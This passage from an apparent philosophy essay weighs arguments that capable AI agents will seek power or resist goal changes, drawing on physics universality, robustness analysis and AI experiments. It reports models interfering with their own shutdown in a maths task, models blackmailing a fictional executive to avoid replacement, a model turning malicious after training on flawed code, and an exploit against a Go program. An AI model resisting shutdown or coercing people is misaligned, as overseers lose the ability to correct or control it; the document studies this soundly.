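| Tarsney | A random draw in which shuffling makes no difference, over final outcomes only | A finite series of choices, some of which give strictly more control | More control is more likely than less, but many options can't be ranked |

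The difficulty of ranking options shrinks when an agent could get nearly absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, such power is at least nearly as good as any other position. An agent that wants one outcome out of four, and can achieve it with a probability of only one half, would accept almost a 50% risk of failure to get complete control. In the same position, the easily pleased agent would accept a risk of less than one in six, and it would accept no risk at all if it could already rule out the outcome it dreads. So the forecast is strongest for a superhuman agent with a good chance of gaining control and poor prospects without it. It may be nearly uninformative in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous.

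Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. If friends ordering pizza are all willing to go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has complete control over the toppings. His argument is therefore compatible with most of Thorstad's, and they disagree mainly about how useful it is to know what an agent with unknown goals would do.

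### Language models and shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested thirteen leading models. The researchers asked each model to solve maths problems and warned it partway through that continuing would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

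The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Newer systems have since overtaken all three. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

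In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried making the request clearer in other ways. When they told three leading models how to carry out the shutdown, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system was about to replace them and they would be wiped.

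Thorstad argues that these results don't justify a forecast of catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and after the plain instruction to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He's right about the forecast, but the last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because all three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time before that instruction, and real users won't always remember to add it.

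### Goal pursuit or unclear instructions

Strevens's procedure of removing one factor at a time helps to separate the explanations. When the DeepMind researchers clarified the instructions, the behaviour went away, so unclear instructions were a difference-maker, at least in the models they tested. Goal pursuit may have been one too, since the behaviour could depend on both, as a fire needs both a match and oxygen.

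The results fit some goals better than others. If the models had resisted in order to survive, news that they were going to be wiped should have made them resist more. If their goal had been to finish the maths no matter what, a clearer request wouldn't have helped, since complying still left the problems unsolved. The results fit better with models that were trying to do what the user wanted and took that to be mainly the answers. But doing what the user wants is also a goal, and pursuing it involves planning around obstacles. Clearer instructions may have changed what the models were trying to achieve without making them less goal-directed.

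Grok 4 fits this explanation less well. It still resisted about two-thirds of the time after a fairly explicit instruction, and stopped almost entirely only when that instruction outranked all the others. It may have given the original task more weight or interpreted the messages differently, but we can't determine from the rates alone why it resisted.

A request can also change what a rational agent believes. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but prefers dropping it when asked. Suppose an agent values continued operation at 10 and a disaster at −1,000, and puts the chance of disaster if it stays on at one in a thousand. Staying on is worth about 9 and shutting down is worth 0, so it stays on. If a human's request to stop raises the estimated chance to one in twenty, staying on is worth about −40, so the same agent shuts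 down. Thornley's theorem still holds for this agent, which wants to shut down because it expects to do more harm than good. However, the argument works only if the agent trusts the person asking and cares about the people a disaster would harm.

The dog and the experiments both suggest that the content of the goal, which the thesis omits, can reverse its forecast. A defender can reply that a clear instruction is a simple form of the counteraction Omohundro allowed for. That saves the thesis, but then the forecast depends on how reliably instructions and training will work in more capable systems, which the thesis doesn't cover.

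These tests leave that question open because little was at stake. A model that continues with its maths problems gains a few more answers and almost no control over anything else. Tarsney's argument predicts the most trouble from an agent that could gain a great deal, and a preference too weak to outweigh an instruction in a maths test might outweigh it when the agent has more to gain. A model might also comply because it suspects a test. Models can resist shutdown even when unclear instructions are not the cause. In an Anthropic experiment with fictional emails, Claude 4 learned from the emails that it would be shut down and blackmailed a supervisor to prevent it.

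To test goal pursuit directly, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the wording of the warning the same. One version of the task could stop the model halfway through the problems, and another could stop it after the last one. If the model resisted only in the first version, the unfinished task would be the cause. If it resisted equally in both, the cause would have to be something else, such as a wish to stay on or a habit of removing anything that looks like an obstacle. Repeating the comparison on versions of the same network with more and less reinforcement learning would show whether training for results strengthens the effect.

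## Whether capable optimizers behave alike whatever they are made of

Theorists who expect AI agents to guard their resources usually explain this by saying that such agents pursue goals. They could instead claim that capable systems end up behaving like ideal agents even if they work differently inside. Physicists found something similar for fluids and magnets, which have almost nothing in common at the scale of atoms, and Batterman's version of minimalism grew out of that discovery.

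### Boiling water and manganese fluoride

At 100 °C, water is about 1,600 times as dense as steam. If we heat both in a strong sealed vessel, the steam gets denser and the water lighter until, at 374 °C, nothing distinguishes them. Near this critical temperature T_c, the difference in density follows a simple rule:

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}}-\rho_{\text{gas}}\;\propto\;(T_c-T)^{\beta}.$$

In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim showed that eight simple fluids, including neon, oxygen and methane, follow nearly the same curve as they approach their critical temperatures. The difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as a power of the distance from the critical temperature, with an exponent β close to one third. At that value, bringing a fluid eight times closer to its critical temperature halves the difference. Magnetic order fades in the same way as a magnet warms up. In 1962 Peter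 Heller and George Benedek measured an exponent of 0.335 in manganese fluoride, a crystal in which the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions.

The Ising model, a grid of points that are each up or down, gives almost the same number. In the table, α measures how sharply the heat capacity rises near the critical temperature.

| | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid–vapour experiments | 0.324 and 0.341 | 0.1075 to 0.111 |
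| Manganese fluoride | 0.335 | Two conflicting measurements |
| Ising model in three dimensions | 0.326 | 0.110 |
| Ising model in two dimensions | 0.125 | 0 |
| Theory in which each atom feels only the average of the others | 0.5 | 0 |

The liquid–vapour measurements come from *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*. The three-dimensional Ising values follow from two other exponents that *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) quotes to five or more digits. Most results match well, but some don't. The measurement of 0.341 has a reported error of only 0.002, so it disagrees with the Ising value. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists other "remarkable discrepancies", including the two values of α for manganese fluoride, one too high and one too low. Still, a fluid's exponents are much closer to those of a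 three-dimensional grid of arrows than that grid's exponents are to those of a two-dimensional one.

Physicists call this universality, and systems with the same exponents form a universality class. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* puts many other systems in the Ising class, including mixtures of two liquids, soap-like molecules that clump together in water, and protein solutions. They all have short-range interactions, and a single number, such as a density or a concentration, can describe their order.

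### How averaging removes the details

Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, gives the bell curve as a familiar case of universality. Suppose we draw numbers from a lopsided source whose average is zero, then repeatedly replace each pair of numbers with their sum divided by √2. Each pass leaves the variance unchanged but reduces the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, by 29%. After ten passes only 3% of the skewness remains, and the numbers closely follow a bell curve whatever their source. Numbers from a source with infinite variance never reach the bell curve, so that source belongs to a different class.

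Renormalization repeatedly replaces a detailed description of a material with a coarser one. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff imagined replacing each small block of atoms in a magnet with a single arrow that represents their average magnetic direction. We then work out which interactions between the new arrows would produce the same large-scale behaviour, and repeat the step. Some features of the material grow with each step and others shrink. The interactions may reach a fixed point, where a further step changes nothing. Materials that reach the same fixed point have the same critical exponents.

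The published exponents for the Ising class imply that each time the blocks double in width, the distance from the critical temperature triples, while the most persistent microscopic detail shrinks to about 56% of its former strength. A material that starts 0.1% from its critical temperature stops looking critical after six doublings, when 3% of the detail remains. One that starts 10% away stops looking critical after two doublings, when 32% remains.

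Universality holds only near the critical point, and how near depends on the material. Some experiments on salty liquids seemed to show an exponent of 0.5, and physicists argued for years about whether such liquids belonged to the Ising class. According to *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, physicists now agree that all such liquids do, though this may be visible only in an extremely small range of temperatures.

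### Explaining without resemblance

Batterman and Rice argued in 2014 that in such cases a model explains a system because we can show why most of the system's features don't matter. This contradicts the view of most philosophers, who think a model explains a system by accurately representing the features that matter.

Their main example is the lattice gas, a crude model of a fluid. Identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid, each in one of six directions. When particles meet and their momenta cancel, they turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid is like this, but the average over many particles reproduces how a liquid flows through a pipe. The speed is highest in the middle, zero at the wall, and three-quarters of its maximum halfway between.

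On their account, the explanation has to answer three questions: why certain features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share the necessary features. Renormalization answers them by showing which features survive the averaging. For fluids, these are local interactions, conservation of quantities such as momentum, and enough symmetry. An earlier lattice gas on a square grid also conserved momentum but had too little symmetry, so its flows depended on the grid's orientation. Physicists had to switch to a hexagonal grid to get realistic flows.

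Batterman and Rice's other example comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who explained in 1930 why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation has 100 daughters and 50 sons, who together produce 300 children. Every child has one mother and one father, so the average daughter has three children and the average son has six. Parents who have more sons therefore get more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears. If a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, the ratio settles at one son for every two daughters.

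Fisher's argument doesn't depend on whether the animals are fish or elk, but some details of a species' biology can make it fail. In certain wasps, brothers compete for mates on the fruit where they hatched, so extra sons add few grandchildren. In a simple model by William Hamilton, the best share of sons when n mothers lay eggs together is (n − 1)/2n, which is a quarter for two mothers and 45% for ten. Nobody has a block-averaging step for populations of animals, but counting grandchildren serves the same purpose here by showing which differences between species affect the result.

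### Lange's reply

In *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015), the philosopher Marc Lange objected that this account is closer to the usual one than it seems. A lattice gas and a real fluid belong to the same class because renormalization takes both to the same fixed point. Lange argued that going to that fixed point is a feature they share, so the model still explains by resembling its target in the relevant respect. He also asked why the lattice gas should explain the fluid and not the reverse, since both are members of the same class. Finally, he denied that an explanation has to say why the shared features are so common.

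*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice on the ground that they want to explain a pattern across many systems rather than any one fluid's behaviour. The model doesn't explain the fluid, so there is no asymmetry to account for. The shared fixed point may count as a common feature, but it doesn't tell us how accurately a model has to represent a fluid. We also need answers to the three questions before we can use the lattice gas to explain a particular fluid, since the match might otherwise be a coincidence. By contrast, *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalization can't answer those questions by itself.

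Lange's standard is easier for an agent theorist to meet than Batterman and Rice's. On Lange's view, the theorist has to name features that ideal agents and trained networks share, and show that those features produce the behaviour. Batterman and Rice would also require the theorist to show why the network's other features are irrelevant to that behaviour. Neither side would think it enough that an ideal agent and a network did the same thing once.

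### When the whole model is false

Rice goes further than he did with Batterman. He thinks many models distort everything, including the causes of the behaviour they explain, whereas Strevens and others want to separate a model's true parts from its harmless false ones.

One of Rice's examples is the sharp change at a critical point. The equations for a finite number of particles always give smooth curves, so physicists assume infinitely many particles to get a true phase transition. He argues that this assumption distorts the process responsible for the transition, and that nobody can remove it without losing the explanation. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, makes a similar argument about pendulums in air, whose long-run motion can't be calculated by making small corrections to frictionless motion.

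Defenders of the usual view can answer that large finite systems come very close to the infinite one. The Ising exponents imply that in a magnet ten million atoms across, which is a few millimetres, the transition would be blurred over about one part in 10^11 of the temperature, too little for any thermometer to detect. Although the mathematics may require an infinite magnet, physicists can estimate how little this idealization affects measurements. There is no corresponding estimate for an agent with infinite computing power.

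Rice's biological example is closer to agent theory. Arctic eider ducks dive for mussels in tidal currents. A dive gains the most energy in the middle of the cycle, when the current is slack, but the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end. In 2010 Joel Heath and colleagues modeled a duck that could rest on the water, dive, or climb out onto the ice in each minute of the 372-minute cycle. The model tracked the duck's stomach contents and energy reserves. The schedule that gained the most energy over the whole cycle matched the dives of real ducks better than models that considered only the time available or only the energy gained from each dive. A duck has to digest one meal before it has room for the next, so it can gain more energy by starting early and finishing late.

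This is an optimal policy for a Markov decision process, and it predicts the behaviour of an animal that presumably doesn't solve one. The biological assumptions are also badly wrong. Such models typically assume an infinite population, offspring that are perfect copies of their parents, and selection that rewards only energy. Rice says no real population could evolve this way, but he thinks the model still explains the diving because it shows how the behaviour depends on tides and digestion.

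He justifies such models by universality. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* gives the general rule that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a system if both are in the same universality class. But he also allows a class with only two members, a model and its target, and in that case saying that they share a class adds little to saying that the model fits. Heath and colleagues knew that the model fit because they had watched the ducks. Forecasters can't observe a future AI system, so they have to find out from other systems whether the class is large enough to include it.

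### The claim about AI

The universality claim about AI could be stated as follows. For some behaviour B, every system above a certain level of capability shows B to within some margin of error, whatever its architecture and training, and so does the ideal agent.

Anyone who claims that capable optimizers behave alike has to say which behaviours they share. Fluids and magnets can share critical exponents but not colours or melting points, and capable AI systems might all avoid waste without all resisting shutdown. The claim also needs a measure of capability that doesn't assume the shared behaviour. If "capable" means "achieves a high reward", then it is trivially true that capable systems achieve high rewards. Capable systems could also resemble one another without resembling the ideal agent, so these are two separate claims.

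The claim that capable optimizers behave alike already looks doubtful for some behaviours. Petersen proved that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every sure loss, and such gaps might let it accept shutdown. If so, two agents could be equally hard to exploit and still respond differently to their off switches. Capability alone would then not determine the behaviour, just as knowing that a material is a magnet doesn't determine its critical exponents without the number of dimensions.

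Theorists have proved a version of this claim for very simple environments. Q-learning is a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each state and updates it after every reward. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the updates shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges to the values of an optimal policy. The result doesn't depend on the starting table, the order of exploration or the exact size of the updates. In the corridor example, every such learner ends up with the same values for going left and going right. But the proof requires a table with an entry for every state, and a network working on the internet has no such table.

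For more complicated systems, we would want either a procedure, such as renormalization, that removes architectural detail, or evidence that very different systems behave alike. The retargetability argument comes closest to such a procedure, but it covers only the tendency to end up where there are more options.

Physicists can also start from the evidence. Pools of meltwater on Arctic ice grow from simple shapes into convoluted ones. Rice describes how Christel Hohenegger and colleagues compared the areas and perimeters of hundreds of thousands of these ponds and found that the change occurs at around 100 square metres. This gave them reason to use mathematics from the study of other phase transitions. An equivalent finding for AI would be that some behaviour appears at a similar level of capability in systems built on different principles.

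### Sixteen models and a blackmail plot

The best-known evidence that different models misbehave in similar ways is a study Anthropic published in June 2025, which extended its blackmail experiment with Claude to sixteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model managed a fictional company's email, and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost never did so in a version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals.

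This shows that the behaviour wasn't a quirk of one company's training. It is weak evidence for universality, however, because the models were built in much the same way. Measuring sixteen samples of xenon, similarly, wouldn't show whether magnets behave like xenon. The models were all transformers, a network design from 2017, trained to predict overlapping collections of internet text and then to satisfy human raters. That text includes many stories about blackmail and about machines that refuse to be switched off.

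Blackmail rates also varied more than the claim would suggest. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original scenario, and in a simplified version o3 blackmailed in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. Yet o3 was among the most capable models of the time and one of the three that nearly always resisted shutdown in Palisade's maths test. If capability explained both behaviours, o3 shouldn't be near the top in one test and near the bottom in the other.

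Models from different developers also make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

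An ideal agent with the same information wouldn't make the errors these models share. If models grew more alike only because they were approaching the ideal, their remaining mistakes should have little in common. Shared mistakes suggest a shared source, such as the training text or features of the questions that mislead every model. These models may form a class of their own, and if so, forecasts about the next model should rely on how existing ones behave rather than on theorems about ideal agents.

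More useful evidence would come from systems that learned from different things, such as an agent trained only in simulated worlds, without any human text. If it also began to prevent people from switching it off once it could plan far enough ahead, human text couldn't be the explanation.

### Networks that see the world alike

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that networks trained in different ways are converging on the same internal representation of the world, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They gave pictures to networks trained on images and the pictures' captions to networks trained on text, then checked whether the two networks placed each item close to the same neighbours. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. Huh and colleagues said they couldn't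 tell whether this was a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match.

Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell learned to translate between the internal codes of different text networks without matching examples, which would hardly be possible if the codes were organized in unrelated ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks trained on images and networks trained on text still tended to place the same items near each other.

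Even full convergence would concern what networks perceive more than what they do. A chess program built to win and one built to lose both need to track which pieces are under threat. So this research could eventually support the claim that capable systems share something like an ideal agent's beliefs, but it would leave open whether they share its goals and plans.

### Chess and Go programs

Games allow a cleaner comparison, because programs of very different designs play the same game and we know what an ideal player would achieve. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game chess match between its program AlphaZero and Stockfish. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and judged them by rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 a second and judged them with a network trained entirely on games against itself. AlphaZero won 155 games,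 lost 6 and drew 839.

The programs mostly agreed about results, but their styles differed. AlphaZero was unusually willing to give up pawns or pieces for long-term pressure on the opposing king. An ideal player would have no reason to prefer one style over the other as long as both hold the draw. In a position where four moves win, two perfect players who choose among them at random will pick the same move a quarter of the time. So in chess, capability can at most make the results of games uniform, and players need to choose the same move only when just one is good enough.

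These programs have also since become less independent of one another. Stockfish adopted a small neural network for judging positions in 2020. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a transformer that reached grandmaster strength without searching ahead, but its training task was to predict Stockfish's evaluations. Every chess program also has the goal its designers gave it, so agreement between them isn't evidence about systems whose goals are in doubt.

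Results in Go suggest that strength is an unreliable measure of how close a program is to the ideal. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won nearly every game by surrounding a large group of stones in a way that KataGo failed to detect. A strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. The trick also worked against other Go programs, and it still worked when researchers later replaced the usual type of network with a transformer. The two designs behaved alike in making a mistake that a human player who knew the trick could easily have avoided.

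## Several incompatible models of agents used together

Nobody has shown that trained networks and ideal agents belong to the same universality class, so no single model can yet stand in for every capable AI system. Theorists have instead built several models of agents that contradict each other. Population biologists have long been in a similar position, and they have a method for deciding which conclusions to trust when all their models are false.

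### Levins's trade-off

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, imagined a model that left nothing out, covering genes, ages, physiology, other species and a changing environment. It might need 100 simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the 1960s couldn't solve the equations, and biologists couldn't have interpreted a solution. Biologists therefore had to simplify, and Levins argued that no simplification could maximize generality, realism and precision at once.

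Fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring a few relevant quantities for one population to make precise predictions about it. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism, writing simple equations for predators and prey in the hope that many of the equations' errors would cancel. Levins gave up precision. His models specified little more than whether a curve rises or falls, and he used them to argue, for example, that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions.

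Models of AI agents differ in a similar way. Theorems about expected-utility maximizers are general and precise but unrealistic. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o are precise and come from a real system, but they describe only that system. The idea that a chatbot plays a character applies to every chatbot and fits the way developers train them, but it yields few numbers.

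Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that adding a factor to a model can improve it in all three respects. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, agreed that this can happen with a poor model, but argued that the trade-off appears after modellers have made the easy improvements. He asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms if more terms always helped. Nobody knows whether agent theory has reached the stage where the trade-off appears. If it hasn't, someone may still find one model that is better than all the present ones.

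### Predators, prey and poison

Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. He used the term "robust theorem" for a result that the models have in common, and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. The simplest model is

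$$\frac{dV}{dt}=rV-aVP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=abVP-mP,$$

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a measures how often predators catch prey, and b how well they turn prey into offspring. Both populations rise and fall in endless cycles, with averages of r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the average is 10 of each. Now suppose someone sprays a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2. This lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, so the averages become 8 predators and 14 prey. If the prey is a pest, the spray has made things worse. Californian citrus growers learned this in the 1940s, when DDT killed the beetles that had kept a scale insect under control.

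The simple model assumes that the prey never run out of food. If we limit the prey to 50 by multiplying r by (1 − V/50), the endless cycles disappear, and the populations settle at 10 prey and 8 predators. After spraying, they settle at 14 prey and about 5.8 predators. The cycles depended on the false assumption of unlimited food, but the poison raises the ratio of prey to predators even without that assumption. Weisberg reports that this effect also holds in a third model, in which each predator can eat only a limited amount.

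He divides the method into four steps:

1. Find a result that a varied set of models has in common. Here, a general poison increases the prey relative to the predators.
2. Find the structure that produces the result in each model. In these models, the abundance of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey grow, and the abundance of prey on how fast the predators die.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a claim about real things. This gives the robust theorem: other things being equal, if real populations have this structure, the poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators.
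4. Look for conditions that break the connection. In the simple model, a poison with a killing rate above 1 removes prey faster than they breed, so both species die out. A poison that kills only the prey doesn't change their average number at all.

Some results fail the first step because they depend on the details of one model. In a standard equation for population growth, species that breed quickly have smaller average populations, because they also crash quickly when overcrowded. Levins pointed out that adding deaths from an outside predator can reverse this. With room for 100 animals, a loss rate of 0.2 and a growth rate of r, the population settles at 100 × (1 − 0.2/r), which is 50 when r is 0.4 and 75 when r is 0.8. He compared trusting such a result to examining a map under a microscope, which shows only the paper's fibres.

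### Five models of an agent

At least four other models compete with the single expected-utility maximizer.

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, came to the committee model through finance. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalls asking what utility function a financial market has. Investors can hardly ever extract free money from a market, and many writers thought that anything this hard to exploit must have a utility function. Economists had already shown that a market needn't have one, because its preferences can depend on its history.

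Suppose a market consists of Ann, who keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google, and Ben, who does the reverse. Between them they hold 150 shares of each company. If Ann and Ben are equally rich, the market trades one Apple share for one Google share. If past trades have left Ann with five-sixths of the wealth, it gives up an Apple share only for two Google shares. A utility function that depended only on the market's total holdings would give the same exchange rate in both cases.

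We could try to restore the utility function by counting who owns what as part of the outcome, but the market would still have gaps in its preferences. It would refuse an offer that costs Ann $1 and gives Ben $3, because Ann would refuse, and it would refuse an offer that costs Ben $1 and gives Ann $3, because Ben would. Yet accepting both would make each of them $2 richer. Such losses changed Wentworth's mind, and the contracts in *Why not subagents* are meant to prevent them. He and Lorell concede that members with different beliefs about future offers may not find a contract that suits them both, though such members could also bet with each other.

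Active inference is a model from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. In Levine's version, the agent has a goal distribution g, which assigns high probabilities to the observations it wants. It prefers policies with a low score on

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right]-\sum_t I(z_t;x_t).$$

The first term is how surprising the agent's future observations x would be if g were true. An animal whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising, so it looks for warmth. The second term is the information each observation gives about the world's hidden state z. Levine shows that without this term the agent is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of g.

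The second term can change what the agent does. Suppose g assigns probability 0.7 to warmth and 0.3 to cold. A room that is certainly warm scores 0.36, and one that is certainly cold scores 1.20. In a third room, a hidden coin toss has decided the temperature. The average surprise there is 0.78, but feeling the temperature reveals the result of the toss, which lowers the score by 0.69 to 0.09. The agent therefore prefers the third room, which has the lowest score, even if the coin toss affects nothing else. No expected-utility maximizer whose utility depends only on temperature could have this preference, because the third room's expected utility would be the average of the other two rooms' utilities, which can't be higher than both.

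Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a theory of coalitional agency in 2025 to combine the strengths of expected-utility theory and active inference. He treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. If the coalition added up its members' utilities, each member would gain by exaggerating how much it cared. Ngo therefore looks for procedures that make honest cooperation worthwhile, such as prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for actions and votes for values.

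His sketch leaves the exact rules open. One well-known rule from bargaining theory multiplies the members' expected gains. If Ann and Ben both want a single prize worth 1, giving it to either of them scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin for it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A coalition using this rule also prefers a gamble to either of its possible results, this time for the sake of fairness.

The last model treats a language network as a predictor of text that can play many characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated it in 2023 with a guessing game in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and the user asks yes-or-no questions about it. If the user regenerates the chatbot's final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot never settled on an object and was only producing the replies that someone who had chosen one might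 give.

This model also makes sense of an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The network then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on security. The code was equally bad in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when the user hadn't asked for the flaws.

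Some of these models are compatible if they describe different levels of a system. Each member of a committee could be an expected-utility maximizer, and a predictor could play a character who maximizes expected utility. But the models conflict as descriptions of the whole system. Given the same rooms, the maximizer picks the warm one and the active-inference agent picks the one with the coin. Rewriting the story without changing the facts shouldn't change the maximizer's choice, but it might change the predictor's.

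### What the models agree on

We can apply the first step of robustness analysis by asking the same three questions about each model. Would the agent it describes keep its options open? Would that agent resist changes to its goals? Could we assign it one stable utility function?

Suppose the agent can pick up a key to a second room. Having the key doesn't rule out any plan that was possible before, so a maximizer's best plan can't get worse, and it will pay for the key if the plan improves enough. The same is true of the active-inference agent, which picks the plan with the lowest score. A committee member who can veto later decisions loses nothing if the group accepts a free key. But if the key costs Ann and Ben $1 each and is worth $5 to Ann and nothing to Ben, Ben will refuse unless Ann compensates him. A bargaining coalition also compares plans by a score, so it will take a free key.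 The predictor's behaviour depends on the text it is continuing, so it might leave the key when writing about a hermit but would take it when writing about a burglar.

Suppose an engineer offers to change what the agent wants. A maximizer that judges the change by its present goals usually refuses, as Gallow's Sia did. The active-inference agent usually refuses too, because if the engineer changed its preferred temperature to 20 °C, it would let itself get cold, which its present g makes very surprising. Ann would veto a change to her own tastes, but she and Ben might sign a contract that changes what they choose together. A market also does nothing to stop wealth from moving between its traders, although this changes its prices. The predictor's response depends on the character it is predicting, which may well resist if the story is about a rebellious robot.

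| | Keeps its options open | Resists changes to its goals | One stable utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximizer | Yes, and pays for useful ones | Usually, if it judges by its present goals | Yes, by definition |
| Committee or market | Takes free ones, and pays if every member gains | Members protect their own goals but may change the group's | No, unless contracts remove the gaps |
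| Active-inference agent | Yes, and also pays for information | Usually, if it judges by its present goals | Not over observations alone |
| Coalitional agent | Yes, if its rule scores whole plans | Members protect their own goals but may change the group's | Not under the bargaining rule |
| Character predictor | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | No, though a character may have one |

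Four of the five models share the modest result that the agent won't give up a useful option for nothing. They share it because, in each, either the agent or its members compare plans by their expected results, using a standard that stays fixed during the comparison. The robust theorem is therefore that, other things being equal, a system with this structure keeps useful options when it would gain nothing by giving them up.

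Several things would break the theorem. A general may burn a bridge behind his army so that the enemy knows he can't retreat. A dieter may refuse to keep chocolate in the house because she doesn't trust her future self. If choosing takes effort, a longer menu can be a burden. An agent might also simply dislike carrying keys, as Gallow's Sia could.

The prediction that an agent will resist changes to its goals holds only in a weaker form. Whatever compares the plans tends to protect the standard it uses to compare them, so the members of a committee tend to protect their own tastes, not the preferences of the group. Whether to expect an AI system to defend its overall goals therefore depends on whether it is more like a single maximizer or a committee.

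A single stable utility function appears in only one row, so it isn't a robust result. The theorem about options doesn't depend on it. But the theorem is much weaker than a forecast that AI systems will gather resources at other people's expense, because it covers only options that have no downside, and taking someone else's resources usually has one.

### Whether agreement between false models counts as evidence

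Orzack and Sober thought robustness analysis could show less than was claimed for it. If we know at least one of our models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if all the models are false, or if we don't know whether any is true, Orzack and Sober argue that the models' agreement on a result is no evidence for it.

For example, one model of falling bodies might treat gravity as constant, another might let it weaken with height, and a third might include the rotation of the Earth. In all three, a feather and a hammer dropped from the same height land together. In an ordinary room, the hammer lands first because of air resistance, which all three models leave out.

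Levins denied offering agreement among models as a substitute for observation. Modelers use observation to choose the core assumption that the models share, and later to test what follows from it. In his view, looking for robust theorems is a way to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding a system.

Weisberg replies that robustness analysis identifies hypotheses without confirming them. The confirmation comes from earlier successes with the same mathematics. Ecologists have good evidence that equations like those for predators and prey can represent real populations, so they can trust that what follows from the equations will usually hold in a population that fits them. This supports only the conditional claim, so to predict what a particular poison will do, a biologist also has to show that the predators and prey have the relevant structure and that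 nothing else interferes. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* lists several other philosophers who, like Orzack and Sober, deny that robustness can confirm anything.

Agent theorists have only part of the support that Weisberg relies on. Engineers have used Markov decision processes and expected utility to build programs that play games and control machines, which is good evidence that this mathematics can represent those tasks. There is much less evidence that it can represent a language model that spends a day working on the internet, and it's uncertain whether such a model has the structure that the theorem requires. One could test this by giving a network the same task in many stories and checking whether it always takes the key. If its behaviour changed with the character, the theorem wouldn't apply to the network as a whole.

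Agreement is also weaker evidence when models have a common origin. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each of four models has a 70% chance of being right. If the models err independently and all four agree, the chance that they are right is about 97%. If the last three are copies of the first, the chance is still 70%. Agreement supports an answer only when the models do better than a coin toss, so if each were right half the time, even independent agreement would leave the chance at 50%.

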